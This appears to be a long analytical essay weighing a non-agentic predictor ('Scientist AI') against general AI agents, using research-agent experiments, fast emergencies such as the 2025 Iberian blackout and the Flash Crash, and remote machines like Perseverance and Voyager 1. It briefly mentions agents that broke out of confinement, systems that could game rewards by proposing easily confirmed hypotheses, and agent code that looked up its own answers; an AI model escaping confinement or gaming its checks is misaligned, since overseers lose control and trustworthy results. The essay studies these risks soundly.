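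A developer could try to close the gap by training the predictor itself on live feedback. Bengio and colleagues warn that this would bring back the pressure to steer the world, which their design is meant to remove. Such a system might learn faster, as Gwern argues, but it would no longer be a trustworthy predictor.

### Learning by trial and error

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, is Gwern's best example of what acting can add. It first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games, then improved by playing against itself. Gwern credits the self-play with taking it from professional level to well beyond any human. The self-play games contained positions that people had never reached, so a predictor trained only on the human games would have lacked what AlphaGo learned from those positions.

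Self-play doesn't require a general agent, though. A program that can only place stones on a simulated board can play millions of games, and developers could add those games to a predictor's dataset. Other problems where a computer can check the answer don't require a general agent either. Zitnik notes that in mathematics and program search, generating many candidate solutions and scoring each one has tightened the known bounds on some decades-old problems. A predictor could help choose the candidates, and an ordinary program could check them.

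The success of reinforcement learning in today's leading models is harder to dismiss. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1 and o3 models to show that working through an explanation makes predictions more coherent. OpenAI developed that ability largely through reinforcement learning, whereas the Scientist AI would have to acquire something similar by learning which explanations best account for its data. Nobody will know whether this works as well until somebody builds a Scientist AI at scale. If it works much worse, Gwern's objection will be right about the predictors people can have in practice.

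Reinforcement learning is easier in mathematics than in a biology laboratory. Checking a candidate solution in mathematics often takes almost no time or money, so a program can fail a million times. A biologist may be able to run only ten experiments and needs to know which ones to choose. Zitnik wants AI systems that learn over time from sparse, delayed and noisy laboratory results. A Scientist AI could use those results as data, but its developers couldn't reward it for proposing a hypothesis that turned out well, so it might improve more slowly at proposing them. However, a system rewarded for confirmed hypotheses could learn to propose safe ones or to favour tests that confirm almost anything, and a Scientist AI would avoid this problem.

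### What research agents have done so far

Research by AI agents gives some idea of what people would miss with only a predictor. One of the best-known systems is Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse. As Undark (2026) describes it, Robin searched the scientific literature, identified a possible drug for a condition that causes vision loss, proposed experiments to test it, and analysed the data. People did the laboratory work in between. A predictor and a generator of candidates could in principle have supplied each of Robin's contributions, because each was information for people to use. Robin's advantage was that nobody had to think of each question. Zitnik reports that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but she describes the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as still often anecdotal.

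In computational work, agents can run the experiments too. *AutoScientists* (Gao, 2026) describes teams of agents that organise themselves to run long series of experiments. They found a better method for predicting how mutations affect the binding between the coronavirus's spike protein and ACE2, the human receptor it attaches to. The new method beat the previous best by 12.5% on how closely the predicted ranking of variants matched the measured one. Without modification, it also beat the previous best by 6.5% across all 217 sets of measurements in ProteinGym, a standard collection. The wider test makes it less likely that the method only suited one set.

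A scaffold could plausibly have obtained this result by asking a predictor which change to the method was most likely to raise the score, running the code and asking again. Nobody would want to approve every run by hand, so the loop would have to be automatic, which would make it a kind of agent. But it would need only a computer to run code on and a fixed score to improve, not a bank account, email or a laboratory. It would therefore be more like the gate controller at the dam than a general agent, as long as it stayed confined to the computer. The agents in the incidents Bengio wrote about in September 2026 had broken out of their confinement.

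The broadest test so far involved 936 agents and lasted twelve weeks. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv led the experiment (summarised in Maier 2026, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*). The agents belonged to 35 human laboratories, whose staff provided hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code, fix it or edit the papers. The agents produced 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. Most of their experiments trained or examined small language models, so other agents could check the results by running the code.

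The agents were good at checking their own and each other's work. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. One laboratory founded a journal that handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. While the referees were unavailable, the agent editing the journal read the code behind three submissions and found a serious flaw in each. In one, the program looked up the answers it was supposed to verify. Another agent then checked its own submission, found that the answers had leaked into its data, and withdrew the paper.

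Checking worked much less well when the referees only read the text. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because their authors had openly described the limitation. When a guest editor turned 276 criticisms into programs and ran them on the data, 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones overturned a paper's main conclusion, which suggests the referees were poor judges of which criticisms mattered.

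A predictor that read only the papers would have lacked the same evidence. An honest one would have reported its uncertainty, which is better than raising a false objection, but a person or a script in a sealed environment would still have had to run the code. With people running each step, the 1,408 reviews would have cost far more than $52.65, but they would still have been possible.

The agents contributed fewer new ideas. Their largest topic was continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 of the agents' studies with 166 human papers from major conferences. About 90% of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem, against 20% of the agents' studies. A fix that beat the best existing method appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agents' studies. The comparison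 is unfair to the agents because conference reviewers had already rejected the weaker human papers, while nobody had filtered the agents' work that way.

A comparison with 202 matched human preprints avoids much of that problem. Two AI judges scored the agents' papers about two points higher out of ten for experimental rigour and for keeping claims in line with the evidence. They scored the human papers 0.39 points higher for novelty. The agents' overall lead came entirely from one laboratory with a structured procedure for replicating results. These scores deserve little weight because the judges read only the text, and all 21 text-only judges in the same project failed a basic test with scrambled words.

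The agents could choose their own experiments and adapt as the results came in, but they had fewer good ideas than one would expect if acting in the world reliably produced better ones, as Gwern's argument might suggest. In controlled trials, agents that saw one another's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. The generator in the 2025 paper might avoid some of this, because it samples many informative experiments and doesn't always pick the top one. But the project had no group of people working with a predictor, so we can't tell which arrangement would have produced more ideas. The project's agents also used models available in 2026, and later ones may be more inventive.

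The agents clearly supplied labour, since thirty-five laboratories could not have written 936 studies by hand in twelve weeks. More labour is valuable when it brings results sooner, even if people would eventually make the same discovery without it. If a treatment would save 50,000 people a year, a one-year delay means 50,000 more deaths. Hiring more researchers and automating routine laboratory work would shorten the delay somewhat. A general agent might shorten it more in a field where each test takes seconds than in one where every trial has to follow patients for five years.

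## Which emergencies leave no time for a human decision?

Researchers can usually think between experiments, but a driver approaching a stopped lorry can't. Advice prevents an accident only if someone receives it and acts on it before the harm becomes unavoidable. Every emergency therefore has a time budget:

$$t_{\text{sense}} + t_{\text{predict}} + t_{\text{communicate}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

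A person can make the decision only if there is enough time to detect the danger, predict what it will lead to, alert her, wait for her decision and carry it out. The time available runs from the first detectable sign until nothing can prevent the harm. If a river will flood a town in six hours, a few minutes of human thought hardly matter. But when only a second or two is available, alerting someone and waiting for her decision use up most of it, and an automatic system skips both steps.

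In *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (2000), Marc Green reviewed studies of drivers' reactions and concluded that drivers need about 0.7 seconds to brake when they expect the signal, 1.25 seconds when the brake lights of the car in front come on, and 1.5 seconds when something enters their path by surprise. At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), a surprised driver covers 45 metres before touching the brake, while a system that reacts in 0.2 seconds covers 6 metres. Hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, then takes another 56 metres in either case. If a stationary lorry is 80 metres away, the automatic system stops the car 18 metres short of it, but the driver hits it at about 66 km/h.

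Advice at that moment would make things worse, because she travels another 30 metres for every second she spends listening. But some emergencies leave people no time to decide only because nobody foresaw them, and an earlier warning could save her. If a predictor told her a minute before that there was probably a queue beyond the next bend, she could slow to 20 metres a second and would then need only 55 metres to stop, even without an automatic brake.

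Cyberattacks and incoming missiles can leave as little time to react as icy roads and faulty transformers, with the added difficulty that an opponent can study the defences and adapt.

### Warnings and brakes

Some cars only warn the driver of a likely collision, while others also brake by themselves. Their crash records allow us to compare advice directly with narrow automation. In *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Aukema, Berman and colleagues matched equipment data for 47 million American vehicles with police reports from 13 states. Warnings alone reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 16%, compared with 49% for warnings combined with automatic braking.

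Aukema and her co-authors didn't know how far each car had been driven, so they compared how often cars hit the vehicle in front with how often they were hit from behind. This works if the equipment doesn't affect how often cars are hit from behind, but sudden automatic stops might. If they made a car 20% more likely to be hit from behind, a measured reduction of 49% would correspond to a real one of about 39%, still far more than warnings achieved.

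More recent data give a similar figure. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, which pools data from carmakers and the US road-safety regulator, studied 98 million vehicles. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) found that automatic braking reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49.1%, and those with a fatal or serious injury by 41.8%. The overall reduction grew from 45.5% for model years 2015–2017 to 51.6% for model years 2021–2023. The data show which cars left the factory with automatic braking, but not whether it was switched on.

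Automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists was much less effective, with a reduction of only 8.5%. A pedestrian is harder to recognise than the back of a car and may step out too late for braking to help. Better sensors and faster recognition might increase the reduction.

Large trucks are an exception to the finding that automatic braking works better than warnings. *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2020) covers 62 haulage companies and more than 2 billion miles of driving. Compared with trucks that had neither system, those with only a warning had 44% fewer rear-end crashes, and those with automatic braking had 41% fewer. The institute had not expected this result and suggested that it might reflect who drives trucks and how, or differences between the systems. If professional drivers do respond better to warnings,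 a task can need automation for most people but not for the best-trained ones.

### Relays, insulin pumps and trading halts

No person can react fast enough to stop a fault on a power grid. When a tree touches a high-voltage line, a protective relay detects the surge of current and opens a circuit breaker, typically within about a tenth of a second. Longer delays can damage equipment and destabilise nearby power stations.

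Grid operators also use pre-authorised responses that affect customers. *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021*, a report by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, describes how a series of equipment trips split the continental European grid in two that day. The north-western part was short of power, so its frequency fell below the normal 50 hertz. According to the report, reserves switched on automatically, and factories that had agreed by contract to be cut off in an emergency lost their supply. This stopped the fall without anyone having to call the factories first. Operators then brought the frequency back to normal by hand, and the public noticed very little.

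People with type 1 diabetes have plenty of time for each dosing decision, because injected insulin takes effect over an hour or more. But a sensor that measures blood glucose every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, many of them while the patient is asleep. A closed-loop pump uses these readings to adjust the dose automatically. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019), Brown and colleagues tested one in a trial of 168 people. Patients with the closed loop went from spending 61% of their time in the target glucose range to 71%. The comparison group, who had sensors and pumps but made the adjustments themselves, stayed at 59%. The closed loop added about 2.6 hours a day in the target range. One patient using it developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, after the insulin delivery equipment failed.

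Stock exchanges use automation to give people more time to decide. American exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, halt it again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. They halted trading on four days in March 2020 as the pandemic spread. We can't tell how much the halts helped, because nobody knows how prices would have moved without them.

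A badly chosen rule can add to the panic. In January 2016 China began halting stock trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5% and closing it for the day when the fall reached 7%. The two thresholds were so close that traders who saw the first halt had a reason to sell before the second. Trading closed early on two of the first four days, and the regulator suspended the rule.

All of these tasks need automation, but none needs a general agent. The brake measures the distance to whatever is ahead, the relay measures current, the insulin pump measures glucose and the exchange measures prices. Each system can take only a few actions, and its designers knew roughly which situations it would face. Adding knowledge of electricity or finance would not make the pump work better.

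### Deciding before the emergency

Even if a predictor can't help during an emergency, it can be very useful beforehand. A grid operator could ask it which combinations of weather, demand and broken equipment are most likely to cause a blackout, including ones that have never occurred. For each, she could ask what would happen if a particular line opened, a battery discharged or a factory lost its supply. She would then choose a response, get the consent of the people it would affect, and install a simple device to trigger it.

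She would also have to choose the threshold. Suppose that a false alarm costs $C$, and that acting when the danger is real saves $L$. If the probability of danger is $p$, acting is worthwhile when $pL$ is greater than $(1-p)C$, which gives

$$p > \frac{C}{C + L}$$

The water board that opens a dam's gate when the chance of overtopping passes 20% could have calculated that threshold from the damage opening the gate would cause or prevent. If opening it unnecessarily does $1 million of damage to fields, and opening it when necessary saves $4 million, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The predictor can estimate the probabilities and the damage in advance.

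Frequent checks make false alarms a serious problem. A device that checks a condition every second does so about 31.5 million times a year, so even one false alarm per million checks would mean roughly 32 a year. Engineers can test for false alarms by running the device's rule on old records and simulated emergencies. They should also test the rule together with all the others, because a response that is sensible alone may be harmful when a hundred other devices respond at once. A predictor would be particularly helpful for this combined test, because no one person knows how a whole country's devices will interact.

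The device that acts doesn't have to contain the predictor. A large model might take several seconds to answer, which is too slow for a brake or a relay, while a rule the model helped write can run on a cheap chip. But the chip can't detect situations that the rule's authors never imagined. If such a situation also develops too fast for people to respond, neither the rule nor the operator can deal with it, and an agent that can improvise might look like the only option.

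### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 looks like an emergency that left no time for a human decision. More than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, and it was the first blackout in Europe in which a cascade of excessive voltage brought down the grid. The automatic defences worked as their designers intended but didn't prevent the blackout.

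Operators can lower a grid's voltage by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Generators can absorb it too. In Spain, wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. If a plant halved its output, it also halved the reactive power it absorbed, which pushed the voltage up.

In the half hour before the blackout, power twice began to swing back and forth across the grid. Spanish and French operators calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised the voltage. When the voltage dipped during the swings, operators had disconnected some of the reactors that keep it down, and these could be reconnected only by hand. At 12:32, only about 58% of the Spanish reactors' capacity was in use, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the official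 expert panel's presentation of its final report.

The voltage then rose for nearly a minute. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped and disconnected 355 megawatts of generation. Nineteen seconds later, the grid lost another 727 megawatts near Badajoz, and in the next two seconds 928 megawatts more in several provinces. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. By 12:33:19, 22 seconds after the first trip, the grids of Spain and Portugal were losing synchronization with the rest of Europe.

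The automatic defences responded by cutting off customers. Engineers had designed them mainly for a shortage of power, which makes the frequency fall. When the voltage is already too high, cutting off customers can raise it further, because voltage rises on lightly loaded lines. The protection at individual plants was also pre-authorised, and was meant to save the equipment from damage. Together, the plants' disconnections brought down the grid. Some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules required, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

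A general agent controlling the reactors could probably have connected them in time, but so could a controller that measured only the voltage. The panel recommended automatic control of the reactors. It also recommended that generators respond to voltage wherever possible and that Spain apply the normal European upper limit of 420 kilovolts. Spanish rules had allowed 435 kilovolts, and some generators were allowed to disconnect above that level, so there was no margin. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

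An agent that understood the whole grid might have done more good earlier, by recognising that the measures against the swings were raising the voltage. But people had half an hour to recognise this, which is enough time to ask a predictor what reconnecting a particular line would do. They also had other warnings. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, notes that the voltage had risen above its normal range at many places in Spain during the morning. In a presentation on the blackout, Bialek (2026) stresses that the rise was not unexpected, and blames the slow response partly on the manual reactors and partly on transformers with built-in delays. Only ten conventional power stations were adjusting to the voltage, and few of them were in the south.

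The causes of this unprecedented blackout had occurred before. Generators in Spain had previously failed to deliver the expected reactive power, according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). The same article reports that Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, denies having failed and says it has already adopted or is adopting many of the recommendations. The panel assigned no legal responsibility. Whoever was responsible, the grid needed well-understood equipment and wider margins far more than an AI agent.

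Another reason to doubt that a general agent would help in an emergency this short is that nobody can hire a contractor, move a generator or persuade a minister in 22 seconds. Only switches, valves and batteries that already have a remote control can make any difference. Engineers can therefore list all the useful actions in advance, even if they can't foresee the emergency. A controller restricted to that list could use a fast model of the grid to search for a good combination. It would be a sophisticated agent, and possibly a risky one, but it would need to know only about the grid and plan only a few seconds ahead. Bengio and colleagues include a short planning horizon among the ways to make an agent less dangerous.

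### The Flash Crash and Knight Capital

In financial markets, programs can react to one another faster than people can follow. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, an event known as the Flash Crash. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the two US market regulators, describes how it happened. Traders were already nervous when a large investor used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of S&P 500 futures contracts. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

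On 6 May 2010, US stock index futures fell more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied and then began to recover. Many individual shares had no such pause and kept falling, and a few traded for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level. The causes are still disputed. A British trader later pleaded guilty to placing deceptive orders that day.

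A general agent might have recognised the loop and bought shares until prices recovered, but it would have needed a lot of money and permission to risk it in a situation it had never seen before. A five-second trading pause achieved much the same for the futures, under a rule that didn't require anyone to understand the cause. A simpler change, making the selling program take account of the price, would have prevented part of the problem by slowing its sales as the market fell.

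Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, had much more time. On 1 August 2012, it began using new software for customer orders, but a technician had failed to copy it to one of eight servers. A signal meant for the new software activated an old function on that server, which kept sending orders after customers had received all their shares. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

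Gwern is not surprised by the loss. He argues that a high-frequency trading firm can't stay profitable with many people in its loops, so the few it has struggle to find a fault before the losses mount. People are too slow to check individual trades, but 45 minutes was long enough for someone to shut the system down. Before the market opened, the firm's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Employees then made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working. A predictor that could read the code and the emails might have found the fault within minutes. A simple program that enforced a limit on the firm's total position would have stopped the trading without anyone having to diagnose the fault.

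In both cases, there was a safe way to stop. A market can close for five seconds, and a firm can stop trading for a morning with some harm to its customers. A power grid can't stop safely, because stopping it is the disaster to be prevented. The same is true of an aircraft in flight or a patient on a ventilator. In a fast and unfamiliar emergency, a system that can stop safely needs only a reliable way to detect that something is wrong, while one that can't needs a good response, which is much harder to specify in advance.

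### When fewer events wait for people

More of the economy may come to resemble high-frequency trading. Gwern points out that if a person accounts for half of a trading system's decision time, speeding up everything else can at most double the system's pace. Firms therefore have a reason to remove the person, and each firm that does so leaves the others less time to react. If programs also order goods, set prices, move electricity and lend money, a fault could spread through several industries before anyone reads the first alarm.

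The best argument from speed for a general agent is that an emergency can involve several industries at once. Suppose a payment network fails and delivery companies' software cancels thousands of journeys, including fuel deliveries to power stations. The grid's controller detects only a shortage of fuel, and the bank's detects only missing payments. Each industry's narrow controller might respond correctly to what it can measure and still make the overall problem worse, as the power plants in Spain did. An agent with knowledge of all the industries and control over parts of each could coordinate their responses.

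A general AI agent could also cause an even larger failure. An unfamiliar emergency would be unfamiliar to the agent too, and nobody could check its decisions before they took effect. Unlike a fixed rule, the agent could adjust as results came in, but only if it had standing authority over banks, lorries and power stations. People would be giving it that authority every day for an emergency that might happen once in ten years.

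Most of these chains would also have slower links. For example, a power station with three days' fuel in its yard can keep running while people repair the payment system. In finance, speed is almost entirely a matter of choice. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) that exchanges collect orders and match them in frequent batches, perhaps ten times a second, so that traders would gain little from being a few microseconds faster. A tenth of a second is still far too short for a person to make a decision, but exchanges could use longer intervals wherever a market could tolerate them.

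Electricity can't be paused while people decide what to do, but batteries, spare reactors and wider voltage margins give a grid more time before it fails. People could use a predictor to decide where such reserves would be most useful, by estimating which links between industries would spread a failure fastest. But keeping reserves costs money, and a company without them will look more efficient than its rivals until something goes wrong. If companies and regulators let the reserves disappear, emergencies that people could once have handled will become too fast for them, and the argument for a general agent will become stronger.

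## Can distant or long-running machines be operated on human instructions?

On Earth, a machine can usually alert a person in a fraction of a second, but a radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes to travel the average distance to Mars, 225 million kilometres, and sometimes takes more than 20. If someone on Earth steered NASA's Perseverance rover using its camera images when signals took 20 minutes each way, the rover would react to each image 40 minutes after taking it. At its usual pace of about 93 metres an hour, it would have travelled another 62 metres by then.

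People operate rovers on Mars anyway, by making most of the decisions before the rover moves.

### A day's driving on Mars

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre that runs the mission, describes the usual routine in *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Human planners study images and sketch a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. They send the plan through NASA's network of large antennas, the rover carries it out, and they learn the result later. The signal delay alone would allow dozens of exchanges a day, but planning takes hours and the antennas are also needed for other work. In a video quoted by *NASA's Perseverance rover now has its own 'GPS' on Mars*, JPL roboticist Vandi Verma compared the rover to someone alone in a desert who gets one phone call a day to ask where she is.

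According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead*, the rover's driving software looks up to 15 metres ahead and picks its own path, avoiding rocks it detects with the stereo cameras and areas the planners have marked as forbidden. It compares successive images to measure how far the rover has moved, since the wheels may be slipping. In 2023 the rover crossed a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak, which was 520 metres wide along the planned route. It drove 759 metres, largely because it had to steer around rocks that didn't show up in the pictures from orbit. The crossing took six days of driving, and NASA estimated that Curiosity, an older rover, would have needed about 12 more days.

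Published figures differ on how much of Perseverance's driving is autonomous. IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) gives about 90% up to October 2024, compared with 6.2% for Curiosity. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) also gives over 90%, but its breakdown of the distance driven up to December 2025 shows 75% in the mode in which the rover steers around obstacles by itself, and 23% in a mode in which it only follows the path sent from Earth. The paper doesn't explain why its 90% and 75% figures differ. The 75% is the better measure of how often the rover was free to choose its own path.

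In December 2025, Anthropic's language model Claude did part of the planners' job. JPL's announcement says it created a route "without the input of human route planners", but Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes a good deal of human involvement. JPL's engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude used images from orbit to lay out a route in ten-metre segments, revised it, and wrote the commands. The engineers ran these through a simulation of the rover that checks more than 500,000 variables, then reviewed the route themselves. They made minor changes, for example at a narrow corridor where photographs from the ground, which Claude hadn't seen, showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly. The rover then drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

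Claude therefore acted as an adviser, and people decided what to send. A trustworthy predictor could do the same job by estimating the chance that the rover would get stuck on each route. According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that using Claude this way would halve the time they spend planning routes, but people had planned them without Claude for decades.

### Two hundred decisions

Suppose a task requires 200 decisions and people can send commands once a day. If they must see the result of each decision before making the next, the task takes 200 days. If they can make 20 decisions at a time, it takes 10 days. This works when they can predict the results of the earlier steps well enough to choose the later ones.

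Some predictions will be wrong. Suppose that each decision after the first in a batch has a probability $q$ of still being right when the machine gets to it, and that the machine stops and waits for the next session if it isn't. With a batch of $b$ decisions, the average number carried out per day is

$$1 + q + q^2 + \dots + q^{b-1} = \frac{1 - q^b}{1 - q}$$

With batches of 20, $q = 0.99$ gives about 18 decisions a day, and the task takes 11 days. It takes 23 days at $q = 0.9$ and 100 days at $q = 0.5$. Longer batches wouldn't help much at $q = 0.9$, because even an endless list of instructions would average only ten decisions a day.

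People could also write instructions for possible surprises, but if each of 20 steps can turn out in two ways, there are about a million possible sequences. Perseverance's planners avoid this problem by letting the driving software steer around individual rocks. A predictor could also help by identifying the doubtful steps. The planners could then put those at the end of the day's plan, or have the rover take a photograph and stop before them.

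The rover's climb out of Jezero Crater in late 2024 shows how unfamiliar ground can keep it from completing a batch of instructions. Maimone and colleagues report that the slope looked like terrain the rover had crossed easily before, but it was so loose that many drives stopped early. The planners noticed exposed rocks on the northern side, guessed that the ground there would be less slippery, and got the rover there by driving it across the slope and backwards.

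Higher up, the ground was so featureless that the software failed 34 times in 75 metres to measure the rover's movement by comparing images. That was 42% of all such failures in the mission up to December 2025, and two drives stopped early. For the next drive, the planners switched off the rule that halts the rover after these failures and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They knew that the ground was firm and that the rover could free itself even if its wheels had turned for 20 metres without moving it forward.

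An agent on the rover might have worked this out immediately and saved a few days, but it might also have switched off a safety rule where that was a mistake. The planners had time to check because the rover was parked safely.

Better narrow automation can also let a machine work longer on each batch of instructions. Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy* reports that the rover's longest autonomous drive was 699.9 metres over three days, and that growing uncertainty about its position prevented longer ones. In February 2026, the rover located itself for the first time by matching its photographs to a map made from orbit. Maimone and colleagues expect this to allow drives of a kilometre or more on a single plan. The software has to recognise a landscape, but it needs no information about the purpose of the drive.

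So far, people have adapted the software. For two months in 2024, the rover couldn't use its autonomous driving because the ground was too steep or too rocky for its cautious settings. A team on Earth changed the limits and parts of the code, and had the new version running on Mars by August 2025. An agent might have done this much sooner, but a predictor could also have sped up the team's work by estimating which limits they could safely relax.

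### Repairing Voyager 1 from Earth

Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, is harder to operate from Earth than a rover because it is so far away and nobody can inspect it. When it stopped sending readable data on 14 November 2023, a command took about 22.5 hours to reach it, and the reply took just as long to come back.

The engineers could still detect its radio signal, and the spacecraft was still receiving and carrying out commands. They suspected the computer that packages data for transmission. In early March 2024 they sent a command prompting it to return a copy of its memory, and on 3 March they saw activity from one section that differed from the rest of the unreadable stream. The copy showed that about 3% of the memory was corrupted (NASA, 2024). The engineers traced this to a single chip, which might have worn out or been hit by an energetic particle.

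The engineers couldn't repair the chip, so they decided to move its code elsewhere in the memory. No free space was large enough for all of it, so they divided the code into sections, changed the sections so that they would still work together, and updated every reference to their old locations. On 18 April they moved the part that packages engineering data, and two days later they heard that it worked. Scientific American reports that all the remaining instruments were sending data again after more than six months of troubleshooting.

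The engineers needed only information and the ability to send commands, even though diagnosing an unfamiliar fault, inventing a repair and testing it looks like work for an agent. The 158 days between the fault and the first successful repair left time for about 84 consecutive exchanges with the spacecraft. A predictor could have suggested which chip had probably failed, or which command would best distinguish between two explanations. It could also have checked the rewritten code for mistakes before anyone sent it.

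The engineers had time because nothing urgent happened to Voyager 1 while they worked. Its antenna pointed towards Earth, it had electricity from decaying plutonium, and it was coasting through space with almost nothing to run into. They lost months of measurements, but the spacecraft survived.

When Voyager 1's computers detect certain faults, they automatically switch to backup equipment, put the spacecraft in a stable configuration and pause normal operations. According to JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026), this gives engineers time to diagnose the fault. In October 2024, a command to turn on a heater triggered this response, and the flight team learned of it only about two days later, when they couldn't find the signal. In October 2026, the signal disappeared again and came back about 48 hours later, before the engineers had sent any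 corrective commands. They found that one group of thrusters had gone offline and the backups had switched on.

The spacecraft now has another fault. NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026) reports that the team noticed on 14 November 2026 that it had stopped sending data. Four days later the spacecraft reached a distance of one light-day from Earth, so sending a command and receiving the reply now takes 48 hours. Engineers can still detect the radio signal, and diagnosis could take weeks or longer, according to IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone*. Antena 3's *Voyager 1, în pericol*, citing CNN, reported that NASA had not yet solved the problem. The engineers may fail this time, perhaps because too little working memory remains, but an agent on board would have to work with the same memory.

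### When a machine can wait

People can deal with an unexpected fault in a distant machine if the machine can reach a safe state and stay there until they have solved the problem. It has to reach that state automatically, because instructions might arrive too late. If people need $n$ exchanges with the machine, the safe state must last longer than

$$n \times (t_{\text{round trip}} + t_{\text{think}})$$

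where the times are those for a signal to go there and back and for people to work out the next command. Suppose Voyager's engineers need 20 exchanges and think for five days between them. At 48 hours per round trip, they need 140 days, and the spacecraft can probably survive for years. A drone that can hover for 20 minutes before its battery runs out fails the same test if its operator needs an hour, even if she is standing under it. It passes if it can land.

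Perseverance can wait weeks for new commands. In January 2025, wildfires near Los Angeles closed JPL and stopped the rover's operations for twelve days. About a year later, it stood still for about a month because Mars was behind the Sun, which makes sending commands risky, according to IFLScience's *Perseverance Has Completed a Marathon on Mars*.

A machine that is safe while it waits for instructions may not stay safe. Spirit, another NASA rover, drove into soft sand in 2009 and never got out. Its engineers spent months testing ways to free it, but it ran on solar power and couldn't tilt its panels towards the low winter Sun. It stopped communicating in March 2010. The main difficulty was the sand and the failure of two of its six wheels, rather than the signal delay, so an agent with the same four working wheels might well have failed too.

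People can manage the work only if waiting for their instructions doesn't make the task fail, even when the machine can wait safely. A rescue robot can wait beside a collapsed wall for a week, but a person trapped behind it may die in that time.

### Oceans, mines, streets and homes

Radio barely penetrates seawater, so underwater vehicles without a cable have to communicate by sound, which carries little data and travels about 1,500 metres a second. Many of them need hardly any instructions. The roughly 4,000 floats in the Argo programme drift about a kilometre down, measure temperature and salinity as they rise, and report by satellite, usually every ten days. If something goes wrong with a larger vehicle in open water, it can drop a weight and float to the surface.

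A submersible under ice can't surface for new instructions. In 2022, the University of Gothenburg's research submersible Ran mapped the underside of an Antarctic ice shelf, travelling up to 17 kilometres into the cavity beneath it. In January 2024 it disappeared on a dive under the same shelf. Nobody knows why, so it's unclear whether a more intelligent controller would have saved it. Even if so, that controller would only have needed to navigate, manage the battery and find the way out.

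Machines in mines are much easier to operate from a distance. The mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks in the Pilbara region of Western Australia and supervises them from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. The trucks follow mapped roads that the public can't enter, so their surroundings are mostly predictable. When something blocks the road, a truck can stop until someone deals with it. Underground, operators on the surface drive loaders by remote control in places where the roof might fall.

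Driverless taxis face more surprises, but a taxi whose software can't choose what to do can usually stop, and a person can respond within seconds. At Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, remote staff advise the software but don't normally drive the cars. If a lane is blocked, for example, they might suggest a way round, and the car's software decides whether it can do so safely. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Ed Markey, Waymo reported that about 70 of these staff were on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If every car is on the road and each person helps one car at a time, cars can get help at most 2.3% of the time on average. Cruise, a competitor that has since closed, told CNBC in 2023 that its cars received help 2% to 4% of the time, with one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars.

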